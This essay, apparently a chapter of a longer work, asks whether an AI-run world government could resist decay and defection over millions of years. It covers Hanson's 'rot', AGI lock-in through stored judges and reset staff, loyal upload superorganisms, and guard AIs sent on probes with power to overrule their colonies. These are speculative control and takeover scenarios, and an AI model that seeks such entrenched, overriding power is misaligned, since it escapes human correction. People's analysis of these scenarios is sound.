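Hanson calls this decay *rot*, meaning that complex structures grow rigid with age and eventually fail. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he describes how programmers keep adapting large software systems to new features, hardware and customers. Each change tends to connect parts that used to work separately. A program with 20 parts has at most 190 pairs that can interfere with each other, while one with 40 parts has up to 780. Further changes therefore take more work, and people make fewer of them. Programmers can reorganise the code to make it flexible again, but this helps only for a while, and they almost always end up discarding the system and writing a new one.

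Hanson sees a similar pattern in law, where codes become more tangled and harder to change until someone like the Roman emperor Justinian orders a simplification. Old firms grow more slowly than young ones, and empires rise and fall.

Some of these examples are weaker than others. Hanson himself cites a finding that old firms are no more likely to die in a given year than young ones, and a power without rivals doesn't need to grow. Justinian's reform suggests that a government can occasionally renew its rules. Software is the most relevant example, because a government of digital minds would run on it. But Hanson says software rots because people keep changing it. A program that nobody changes will produce the same output forever on a faithful copy of its original machine.

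Hanson asks whether a world government would rot, and he has since come to worry that a competent one might last. He notes that biospheres seem to improve with time, as do industries with many competing firms. He also asks whether a very simple government, whose parts hardly depend on one another, would avoid rot.

### No successor in waiting

An industry can stay healthy while its firms decay, because younger firms take over their customers. If a singleton became rigid and incompetent, no outsider could take over its work, because by Bostrom's definition it prevents any threat to its supremacy. Hanson adds that officials who fear no foreign rival are freer to fight each other, enrich themselves and suppress dissent. The decay could continue until the singleton failed, and the digital minds that copy themselves fastest would then be free to multiply.

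*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, a simulation of Old World states, illustrates how internal failure matters more as the threat from rivals shrinks. About 30 percent of the simulated states collapse from within, and growing neighbours annex the rest. The larger a state is, the fewer neighbours can successfully invade it, but very large states don't last correspondingly longer, and all the largest empires collapse from within. These collapses follow from an assumption built into the model, that an agrarian state's elite eventually outgrows the opportunities open to it. A government of digital minds could choose how many ambitious officials to create, so it might avoid this cause of collapse.

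### Do states weaken with age?

In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) tested whether states become more likely to end as they age. They applied survival analysis, a method for studying the risk of death in organisms, to two databases of premodern states, one with 324 and the other with 291. The risk rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off, which allowed a few states to last far longer than usual. In humans, by contrast, the risk of death keeps doubling every six or seven years (Washington State University, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, 2023), so hardly anyone lives much past 100.

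The causes remain uncertain. Scheffer and his co-authors suggest environmental damage, growing inequality, institutions that extract wealth from the population, and increasing complexity. Only the last is clearly rot in Hanson's sense. Resilience also describes archaeological evidence that old societies recover more slowly. The Pueblo maize farmers of what is now the south-western United States went through crises around the years 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and recovered more slowly each time.

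When a state ends is partly a matter of judgement. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, explains that an end date in the larger database may mark a full collapse, a change of political form such as Rome's move from republic to empire, or just a new ruling elite. Some of these changes wouldn't matter to eudaemonic minds. If conspirators seized a singleton but kept its tax on copying, it would still protect leisure. Kemp also cites an earlier study of 42 empires, in which an empire's age had no effect on its risk of ending.

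Missing records could produce much the same pattern as ageing. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, points out that a state that collapsed within a few years may have left nothing for archaeologists to find, or historians may classify it as an uprising. Wand assumes that the true risk never changes, but that a state is more likely to enter the database the longer it lasts. The number of recorded states that lasted *t* years is then proportional to

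e^(−λt) × (1 − e^(−μt)),

where λ is the yearly risk of ending and μ determines how quickly a state becomes noticeable. Suppose λ is 0.5 percent and μ is 1 percent. A state that lasts ten years has about a 10 percent chance of entering the database, while one that lasts 200 years has an 86 percent chance. The most common recorded lifespan is about 110 years, although young states are just as fragile as old ones. With fitted values, Wand's model matches the larger database almost exactly as well as the ageing model does, and the other slightly less well. Wand offers this as a warning about historical data, without claiming to refute the original study.

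The dispute hardly matters for a human government meant to last forever, since even a constant risk of one in 200 a year is far too high. It matters more for a government of machines, which might share only some of human governments' causes of failure.

### Removing the old causes of change

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that such a government could last for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. It would depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The result would be *lock-in*, a state in which some feature of the world, such as its ruling values, is very likely to persist for a very long time. The paper mostly leaves open whether anyone would choose lock-in.

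Finnveden and his co-authors begin with the reasons past governments failed to last. Foreign armies ended many of them, including Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted twelve years. A world government would have no foreign armies to fear. Leaders also died, and their successors had different ideas. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Ending death might therefore do more to keep a regime's ideas constant than to keep a particular ruler in office.

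New technologies have also changed values. Farming gathered people into larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would disappear once there was nothing important left to invent. A dominant power might be safe from such change sooner, because a new invention would be unlikely to help a weak group overpower it. Finally, many governments have fallen to coups. AI soldiers and officials that fully shared the government's goals would neither join a coup nor allow one.

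Natural disasters would still be a threat. The three cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. At that rate, a civilisation would have only about a 37 percent chance of surviving a million years. But the worst eruptions and asteroid strikes do most of their damage by filling the sky with dust, which kills plants and then animals. An AI civilisation with nuclear power, and with copies of everything important in many places, could wait until the sky cleared. The three are less sure about cybersecurity, because one hack might do worldwide damage if power were centralised enough.

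### Keeping a goal unchanged

Founders can't write a constitution that answers questions they never considered. With AGI, they could store a mind that understood what they meant, such as an upload of one of them or an AI that had discussed many hard cases with them. If someone invented a new kind of mind after 50,000 years, officials could start a fresh copy of the stored mind and ask whether the law on leisure applied to the new kind. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

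Ordinary storage errors would be easy to correct. Suppose the government keeps five copies of the judge and follows the majority. At each check, every copy has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupt. At least three copies have to be corrupt to outvote the rest, and the chance of that is about

10 × (1/1,000)³ = 1 in 100 million,

where 10 is the number of ways to choose three copies from five. With one check a year, the chance of ever having a corrupt majority in a million years is about 1 percent. With one check a day, it rises to about 97 percent, but adding two more copies brings it down to about 1.3 percent. Reliability is cheap when errors are independent.

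This calculation fails if the copies share a flaw. Suppose each century brings a new situation with a 1 in 1,000 chance of misleading every copy in the same way. The government would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through a million years without a disastrous ruling, however many copies it kept.

Error correction also can't protect a mind from what it learns. An AI's values may, like human ones, be spread across many habits of thought, and new knowledge could then change them. A judge restored after 50,000 years would have to learn a great deal before it could rule on anything, and somebody would have to summarize that knowledge for it. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest giving several copies different summaries, with the arguments in different orders, and letting them discuss the case. Rulings that depended on the order would be a warning sign. The government could also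 frequently reset most of its working AIs to a tested state, and have fresh copies supervise any that needed long experience. These measures should catch random drift, but they would catch a flaw in the original design only if it made copies disagree or behave visibly badly.

If a question kept causing trouble, the government could refuse to consider it, forbid the branch of philosophy that raised it or, in the extreme case, halt all technological and social change. Given these options, Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to avoid. They are more confident about storing information and preventing disruption than about giving AIs the right goals, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. But a dominant power would have an easier problem than today's developers do, because it could make do with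 AIs of human ability, test them for as long as it liked, and ban more capable ones that might outcompete them.

### Governments staffed by copies

The government's officials could all be copies of one loyal mind. Shulman argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that competition would favour *superorganisms*, groups of related uploads whose members are willing to die for the group's aims. Like the copied surgeon, each member could do one short task while rested and then be deleted. The group could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. Uploads that insisted on surviving would produce less and might be unable to afford their hardware.

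A government could use the same willingness to keep its staff loyal. It could test one saved mind exhaustively, make a billion copies to serve as soldiers, police and civil servants, and replace each copy before experience changed its loyalties. Hanson said on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show that ems would have to retire anyway after roughly a subjective century, because their minds would become too fragile to compete with younger ones. At a thousand times human speed, a subjective century takes about a month, so a million years would include about 12 million changes of staff. If the government used the five-copy check at each change, the chance of a corrupt majority at some point would be about 11 percent.

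Some people might volunteer to become such copies. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. But the survey didn't ask whether people would be willing to die to make room for a copy that already existed.

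Shulman also describes how superorganisms could create a singleton by agreement. Suppose two countries distrust each other, and each is run by copies of a different mind. Joint teams from both groups of copies could inspect each country for treaty violations. The inspectors could be limited to short, public messages and then revert to versions saved before the inspection, so that neither side could use the inspections to gather military secrets. More groups could join until the arrangement covered the world.

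However, these groups would have developed under competition, and their values might already be quite inhuman by the time they could stop it. Shulman therefore suggests selecting and testing the first uploads carefully. Superorganisms could also be dangerous to other states. A state of self-interested uploads would not start a war that killed 90 percent of its inhabitants, but a superorganism might, because it could replace its losses using hardware seized from the enemy.

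Political scientists have found that unity helps autocracies last. *Political science meets physical science* describes work by Levitsky and Way, who attribute the long lives of revolutionary regimes to united elites and the elimination of rival elites. A government of copies of one mind would start out even more united. But an argument that persuaded one official to rebel might persuade them all, leaving no other faction to resist the rebellion.

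Bostrom's safety pacts would be a gentler way to keep officials loyal. The officials could keep their memories, and the agents they had authorised would intervene only if their motives changed. A whole government might sign such a pact and appoint its own earlier version as the agent. That agent would need enough power to overrule the current government, so it would be the real ruler in any dispute. A pact could also preserve a mistake. If the founders were wrong about which minds are conscious and officials discovered the error, the agent might reverse their change of mind.

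### Surviving without improving

According to Finnveden and his co-authors, Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in non-totalitarian countries were obviously richer and happier. A totalitarian world state could stagnate and survive because its officials and subjects would have no such countries to compare it with. Finnveden and his co-authors are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years if it is willing to give up economic growth and new technology, because it would then also avoid much of what might change its values.

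Stagnation might also slow software rot. If software rots because people keep changing it, a power that forbade most changes would have much less to fear from rot.

Bostrom rejects a static society and prefers to steer evolution with taxes and subsidies. But minds would keep finding new ways to pass the tests for leisure or consciousness, so lawmakers would have to keep rewriting the tests. Each amendment might add an exception or tie one rule to another, and in Hanson's account software becomes unmanageable in the same way. The singleton most likely to last may therefore be one that keeps society static.

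### Buying time

A government could secure its power in stages rather than for a million years at once. In MacAskill's 2025 essay, leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Because each stage is twice as long as the last, 17 stages cover more than a million years. With a 95 percent chance of getting through each stage, the government would have about a 42 percent chance of completing all 17. A 90 percent chance of completing them would require about 99.4 percent per stage.

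The last stage alone lasts about 655,000 years, so a 0.6 percent risk over that stage is about one in 100 million per year, a tenth of the yearly risk of one in ten million. MacAskill's idea explains how a government could approach such safety gradually, but it doesn't show that each stage would provide the knowledge needed for the next.

Holden Karnofsky gives another reason to expect lock-in in *Weak point in “most important century”*. He observes that an open society keeps getting new chances to lock itself in, while a few years of a society that favours lock-in could be enough to make it permanent. If an open society had a 1 percent chance of locking itself in each century, the chance that it would do so within 10,000 years would be about 63 percent, and would approach 100 percent over longer periods.

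Even a small chance of lock-in ending would change this result. If a locked-in world has a 0.1 percent chance of reopening each century, it will be locked in about 91 percent of the time in the long run. But each open period will last 10,000 years on average, which is more than enough time for selection to transform a population that doubles every ten days. Eudaemonic minds might therefore all disappear eventually, even if a power protected them 91 percent of the time.

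Karnofsky is "far from confident" in his reasoning. He thinks technology could largely eliminate death, generational change and natural disasters as sources of instability, but he is less sure about military competition between societies. A singleton would have no such competition, so this doubt is mainly about whether one would form. MacAskill isn't confident that the developments he describes will happen, though he considers them reasonably likely.

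### Mortality or complexity?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson (2022) denies that immortality would make values stable. He argues that firms, clubs, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, but their values often change greatly. Software is also immortal, yet it "consistently rots". He also doubts that AIs would keep their values in a separate module that learning leaves untouched, as some people expect.

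A defender of lock-in could answer that firms and nations are made up of people who age and die, and must adapt to a changing world. Software supports Hanson better, because it can rot even if none of its programmers die, but its surroundings also keep changing. AI could remove much of the rot if ageing people and outside change are the main causes. But if complexity itself causes rot, an AI government would suffer from it too, perhaps sooner, because it could write new rules faster than any parliament.

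A government could also keep its goals but lose the ability to carry them out. Its restored judges might still want to tax the fastest copiers, but find the tax system too entangled with everything else for anyone to repair safely. MacAskill expects the lack of outside pressure to help a world government persist, while Hanson expects it to encourage decay. Both could be right if MacAskill is describing the government's values and Hanson is describing its competence.

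Nobody has yet run an AI institution long enough to settle this, but experiments could help. Researchers could set up many AI governments and have each enforce a limit on copying in a simulated economy. Some economies would stay the same, while others would have a steady supply of new inventions. Some governments would regularly reset their staff, and some would also occasionally rewrite their rules from scratch. Researchers would periodically run a copy of the original judge to ask whether it approved of current policy, and would measure how long each government took to make a simple amendment.

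Governments with reset staff in changing economies would be the most informative. If they took longer each year to pass amendments and failed more often, ageing officials couldn't be the cause. If governments that rewrote their rules stayed flexible, a careful power could manage rot. The experiments would also show how often copies of the judge failed at the same time.

Such experiments could reveal decay more easily than they could rule it out. To be 95 percent confident that the yearly risk of failure was below one in ten million, researchers would need about 30 million years of simulated government without a failure. They could get this in one calendar year by running 30,000 governments at a thousand times human speed. But a real power running at that speed would experience a billion years in every million calendar years, so its risk per subjective year would have to be a thousand times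 lower to keep the same risk per calendar year. Each simulated government would also have run for only a thousand subjective years, so the experiments would miss any weakness that takes longer to develop.

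## Space colonies and rivals beyond reach

Even a government that never decayed could lose control of subjects who moved so far away that its orders arrived too late. A message to the nearest star beyond the Sun takes a little over four years, so sending one and getting a reply takes about 8.5 years. In that time, a population of digital minds that had enough hardware to double every ten days could double about 310 times, and a mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience about 8,500 years. A message across the galaxy takes up to 100,000 years.

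Between distant galaxies, some messages would never arrive. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, works out how many messages a colony and its home could exchange before the expansion of the universe separated them for good. A signal that leaves today can only ever reach places that are now within 16.6 billion light years. Olson treats this distance as a budget, which the colonists' trip and all later messages use up:

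R ÷ v + n × R = 16.6 billion light years,

where R is the present distance to the colony, v is the ship's speed as a fraction of the speed of light, and n is the number of messages that can follow one after another. Suppose colonists travel 5 billion light years at 80 percent of the speed of light. The trip uses 6.25 billion light years of the budget, which leaves enough for two messages. The colony can report home and receive one order, but home will never learn whether the colony obeyed. If a civilisation expands at more than about 26 percent of the speed of light, most of its final volume won't be able to send even one message home. Galaxies that gravity holds together in one group, like the Milky Way and Andromeda, can keep exchanging messages indefinitely, though each takes millions of years.

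### Colonists who carry the law with them

Bostrom treats this problem in a footnote as fundamentally technical. His singleton would send out only colonists with a fundamental desire to obey its basic law. The law would require them to give any successors they made the same desire, and to check those successors more strictly as technology improved. The chance of defection would then approach zero. The singleton could delay settling space until it was able to do this reliably.

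A falling chance of defection is not enough, because the number of colonies grows. What has to stay small is the total

N₁p₁ + N₂p₂ + N₃p₃ + …,

where N is the number of colonies in each generation and p is the chance that any one of them defects. This total is the expected number of defections, and the chance of at least one defection can't be higher than that. Suppose every colony founds ten more, so that the eleventh generation has 100 billion colonies, roughly one for every star in the galaxy. Each colony in the first generation has a 1 in 100,000 chance of defecting. The table compares checks that halve this chance in each generation with checks that cut it to a twentieth.

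| Generation | Colonies | Expected defections if the chance halves | Expected defections if it falls to a twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.0025 | 0.000025 |
| 6 | 1 million | 0.31 | 0.000003 |
| 11 | 100 billion | 977 | 0.0000001 |
| All eleven | 111 billion | About 1,220 | 0.0002 |

The chance that any given colony defects approaches zero in both cases, but only the second kind of check keeps the galaxy loyal. If expansion never ended, that chance would have to fall faster than the number of colonies rose. In a single galaxy, it could fall at the same rate, to a tenth of its previous value in each generation, and the total chance of a defection would still be only about 0.001. But each colony in the last generation could then have no more than a one in a million billion chance of defecting.

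That chance has to cover a colony's whole life as well as its founding. If 100 billion colonies each last a billion years, each colony's yearly risk of defecting must be less than one in 10²² to keep the expected number of defections below 0.01. Error correction could preserve the law's text that accurately, but perhaps not the colonists' loyalty to it, and Bostrom offers no estimate.

A single defection might not be fatal, however. A rebel colony surrounded by loyal neighbours could spread only by conquering them, but one at the frontier could settle empty stars. As with hidden sites on Earth, the rebellion grows if each rebel colony founds more than one other, so the checks need to be strictest for the ships that go farthest out.

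Some dangers would leave no time for containment. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, lists ways in which one reckless or hostile star system might destroy a galactic civilisation, such as vacuum decay or machines that copy themselves and attack every inhabited planet. Stone argues that even a tiny chance per system adds up to near certainty. With a one in a billion chance for each of 100 billion systems, the expected number of disasters is 100. Bostrom's tightening checks might answer this, because Stone assumes that the chance doesn't keep falling. But Stone thinks safety would require a governing power that knows every route to disaster, observes any activity that might lead there and can stop it. Stone remarks that these conditions "basically describe God", and wants a ban on interstellar travel until someone can meet them.

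### A guard on every probe

Bostrom's plan depends on the colonists' own motives. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) would instead let colonists have any motives and send a superintelligent AI with them to enforce a few rules. This "nightwatchman" would always keep enough power to overrule everyone in its colony. It would protect property, stop wasteful races for territory, and prevent anyone from destroying the universe or creating suffering on a vast scale. No new probe could leave without a copy of it. Like Bostrom, Forethought would consider delaying expansion, ideally until technology was nearly mature and people knew what the nightwatchman had to prevent.

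A flaw in the guard would be very dangerous because the guard could overpower its colony. Like identical watchers on Earth, guards of a single design could all fail at once. Using several designs would make that much less likely, but would make it more likely that some guards are flawed. If each design has a 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one of ten independent designs is flawed is almost 10 percent. Ten designs are therefore safer than one if a failure stays local, but more dangerous if a single rogue colony can ruin everything. Forethought acknowledges this trade-off, and would probably oppose the plan if nobody could guarantee that the guards would enforce only the narrow code.

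The narrow code would do little for the traits Bostrom wants to protect. The guard would stop colonists from burning stars in a race, but not from outsourcing their minds or giving up leisure to get ahead of one another. Preventing this would require the taxes and tests described earlier, which need frequent revision. Forethought's proposal would let legitimate authorities send updates to the guards, but an update could take 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Each guard would therefore have to write much of its own tax code, and colonies with different inhabitants might end up protecting quite different things.

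### Waiting, or never leaving

Delaying departure loses little of the reachable volume if nobody else sets out in the meantime. By Olson's figures, the reachable distance is 16.6 billion light years and shrinks by about one light year per year, so each year of waiting loses roughly one part in 5.5 billion of that volume. Waiting a million years to perfect the checks would lose less than 0.02 percent of it.

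However, someone would have to enforce the wait. In *A Brief Chat on World Government*, a transcript of a conversation between two members of a discussion group, one speaker proposes banning colonies on Mars and elsewhere until a world government can manage them. The speaker then points out that only something like a world government could enforce the ban, because whoever left first would gain an advantage. The singleton would therefore have to exist before the first ships that could found an independent colony.

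Hanson expects such a government to make the delay permanent. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he imagines a world government that controls population growth, economic competition and changes in values. Independent colonies could undo these controls, and their industries might outcompete those at home. They would also lower the status of the central rulers. Colonists light years away couldn't take an equal part in government without slowing it down enormously, and a single group that escaped and kept expanding could cancel out every other success. He therefore thinks the authorities will be strongly tempted to ban colonisation beyond some manageable limit.

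This prediction rests on a guess about politics centuries from now, but the table above also gives a cautious ruler reason to ban colonies, since any colony could defect. A ban would also be easier to enforce than a law across a galaxy. Light travels from the Sun to Neptune in about four hours, so the government could watch every launch site and react while a ship was still nearby. It would still have to stop every launch for as long as the ban lasted.

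The ban would give up the resources of every star but one. A billion-year ban would also put about a sixth of the volume now reachable permanently out of reach. If the government decayed, as Hanson fears in his Overcoming Bias post on design and selection, no independent colony would survive to start again. Bostrom's plan to postpone colonisation avoids these losses only if the rulers let people leave once the checks are good enough, and rulers who benefit from the delay would make that decision.

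Selection would also favour people who ignored such caution. Olson points out that a power interested only in its home galaxy would gain nothing from colonies too far away to ever signal back, so it would stop expanding at that distance. Such colonies could make up seven-eighths of the final volume of a civilisation able to travel at nearly the speed of light. But if each colony had its own reason to settle the next galaxy, expansion would continue however much the colonists' values changed.

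### When expanding civilisations meet

The possible rivals discussed so far all originate from Earth. If other civilisations exist, a singleton that governs everyone who originates from Earth is still a local power, and Bostrom's argument that rivals will outcompete a local power also applies to it.

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimate when such rivals might meet. They start by asking why humans appeared so early. Evolution seems to have needed several *hard steps*, each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. For n steps, the chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to tⁿ, so with six steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. Some stars last about two thousand times as long as the Sun, so most advanced life should appear far in the future.

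The paper's explanation is that civilisations like ours can arise only before a deadline. Suppose some civilisations are "grabby", meaning that they expand steadily, visibly change the regions they control and prevent new civilisations like ours from arising there. Once they have filled the universe, there are no empty regions left for new civilisations to arise in, so any civilisation that finds its surroundings empty must have arisen early.

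The model has only three parameters. Hanson and colleagues use the history of life on Earth to estimate the number of hard steps, humanity's date to estimate how often grabby civilisations start, and the fact that we see none to estimate how fast they expand. If one starts a billion light years away and we ignore the expansion of the universe, people on Earth can see it coming for nine billion years if it travels at a tenth of the speed of light, but for only about 330 million years if it travels at three-quarters of the speed of light. Seeing nothing is therefore much less surprising if grabby civilisations are fast, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that they expand at more than half the speed of light. They estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

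These estimates depend on strong assumptions. The puzzle is much weaker if evolution needed only one or two hard steps and planets of long-lived stars are mostly uninhabitable. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether expansion would be visible. A search for unusual waste heat from galaxies found no obvious case of a civilisation using most of a galaxy's starlight, but it could have missed machines that spread using less energy. Hanson and his co-authors accept that the empty sky doesn't show how fast grabby civilisations travel if the changes they make are too subtle to notice.

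A civilisation that had banned expansion would be hopelessly outmatched if it met a grabby one. In the model, a grabby civilisation eventually controls at least 100,000 galaxies. At the paper's average of 100 million stars per galaxy, that is at least ten trillion stars, compared with one for a civilisation that stayed in its home system.

A singleton that had expanded into space would be much better off, and Bostrom's argument about rivals would be weaker against it than against a country on Earth. Countries can fall behind exponentially, but a civilisation's territory grows only with the cube of the distance it has covered. If the singleton and its neighbour started at the same time and the singleton expanded 1 percent more slowly, it would hold only about 3 percent less volume in directions where nobody blocked it. If the singleton started a million years late, a neighbour travelling at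 half the speed of light would gain 500,000 light years, which is less than the distance to Andromeda. If the Eudaimonians' reply to Hanson's race for the cosmic commons is right, a civilisation could care about happy lives without slowing down by even 1 percent.

The greater danger comes after the meeting, when neither side can expand further except at the other's expense. The grabby-aliens model does not predict whether they would then fight or keep peaceful borders. In a footnote, Assadi credits Lukas Finnveden with the point that the coordination problem arises again each time civilisations from different planets meet. They would need a common government, a strong treaty or defences that let each ignore the other, with no shared history or institutions to build on. If a civilisation met twelve neighbours, and each meeting had an independent 90 percent chance of ending in one of these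 ways, the chance that all twelve did would be about 28 percent.

A commenter on *A Brief Chat on World Government* is more hopeful, and thinks that either the two sides' AIs will merge their values, or attacking a star system will prove much harder than defending one, so that each side keeps the stars it reached first. These outcomes correspond to Assadi's treaty and strong defence. A singleton could prepare for both, but it couldn't guarantee either on its own.

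### When galaxies lose touch

The expansion of the universe may eventually provide the defence. *Future Evolution of Nearby Large-Scale Structure in a Universe* predicts that gravity will hold the Milky Way, Andromeda and the rest of their small group together while all other galaxies recede faster and faster. When the universe is about 100 billion years old, an observer here will see only one massive galaxy, formed by the merger of Andromeda and the Milky Way. *Future Evolution of Structure in an Accelerating Universe* puts the group's complete isolation later, when the universe is 175 billion years old, about 160 billion years from now.

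After that, no army or message could cross from one group to another, so competition between them would end even without a treaty or a common government. *Accelerating Universe and Event Horizon* shows that distant regions must lose contact if the universe keeps accelerating indefinitely, but might not if the acceleration stops.

The isolation would also come very late. If a singleton first meets its rivals in a billion years, it might then have to live beside them for more than 100 billion years. Any group of galaxies that had lost its conscious minds by the time it became isolated could get no help from outside.

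Isolation also would not stop selection inside each group. Forethought suggests that its guards could switch themselves off once the galaxy groups had separated, because a disaster in one group could no longer spread to the others. That makes sense for vacuum decay. But if the guards had also been taxing the fastest copiers, those copiers would start to take over the group once the guards switched off. A singleton that kept its guards running would then have no outside rivals and could lose control only through its own failures.
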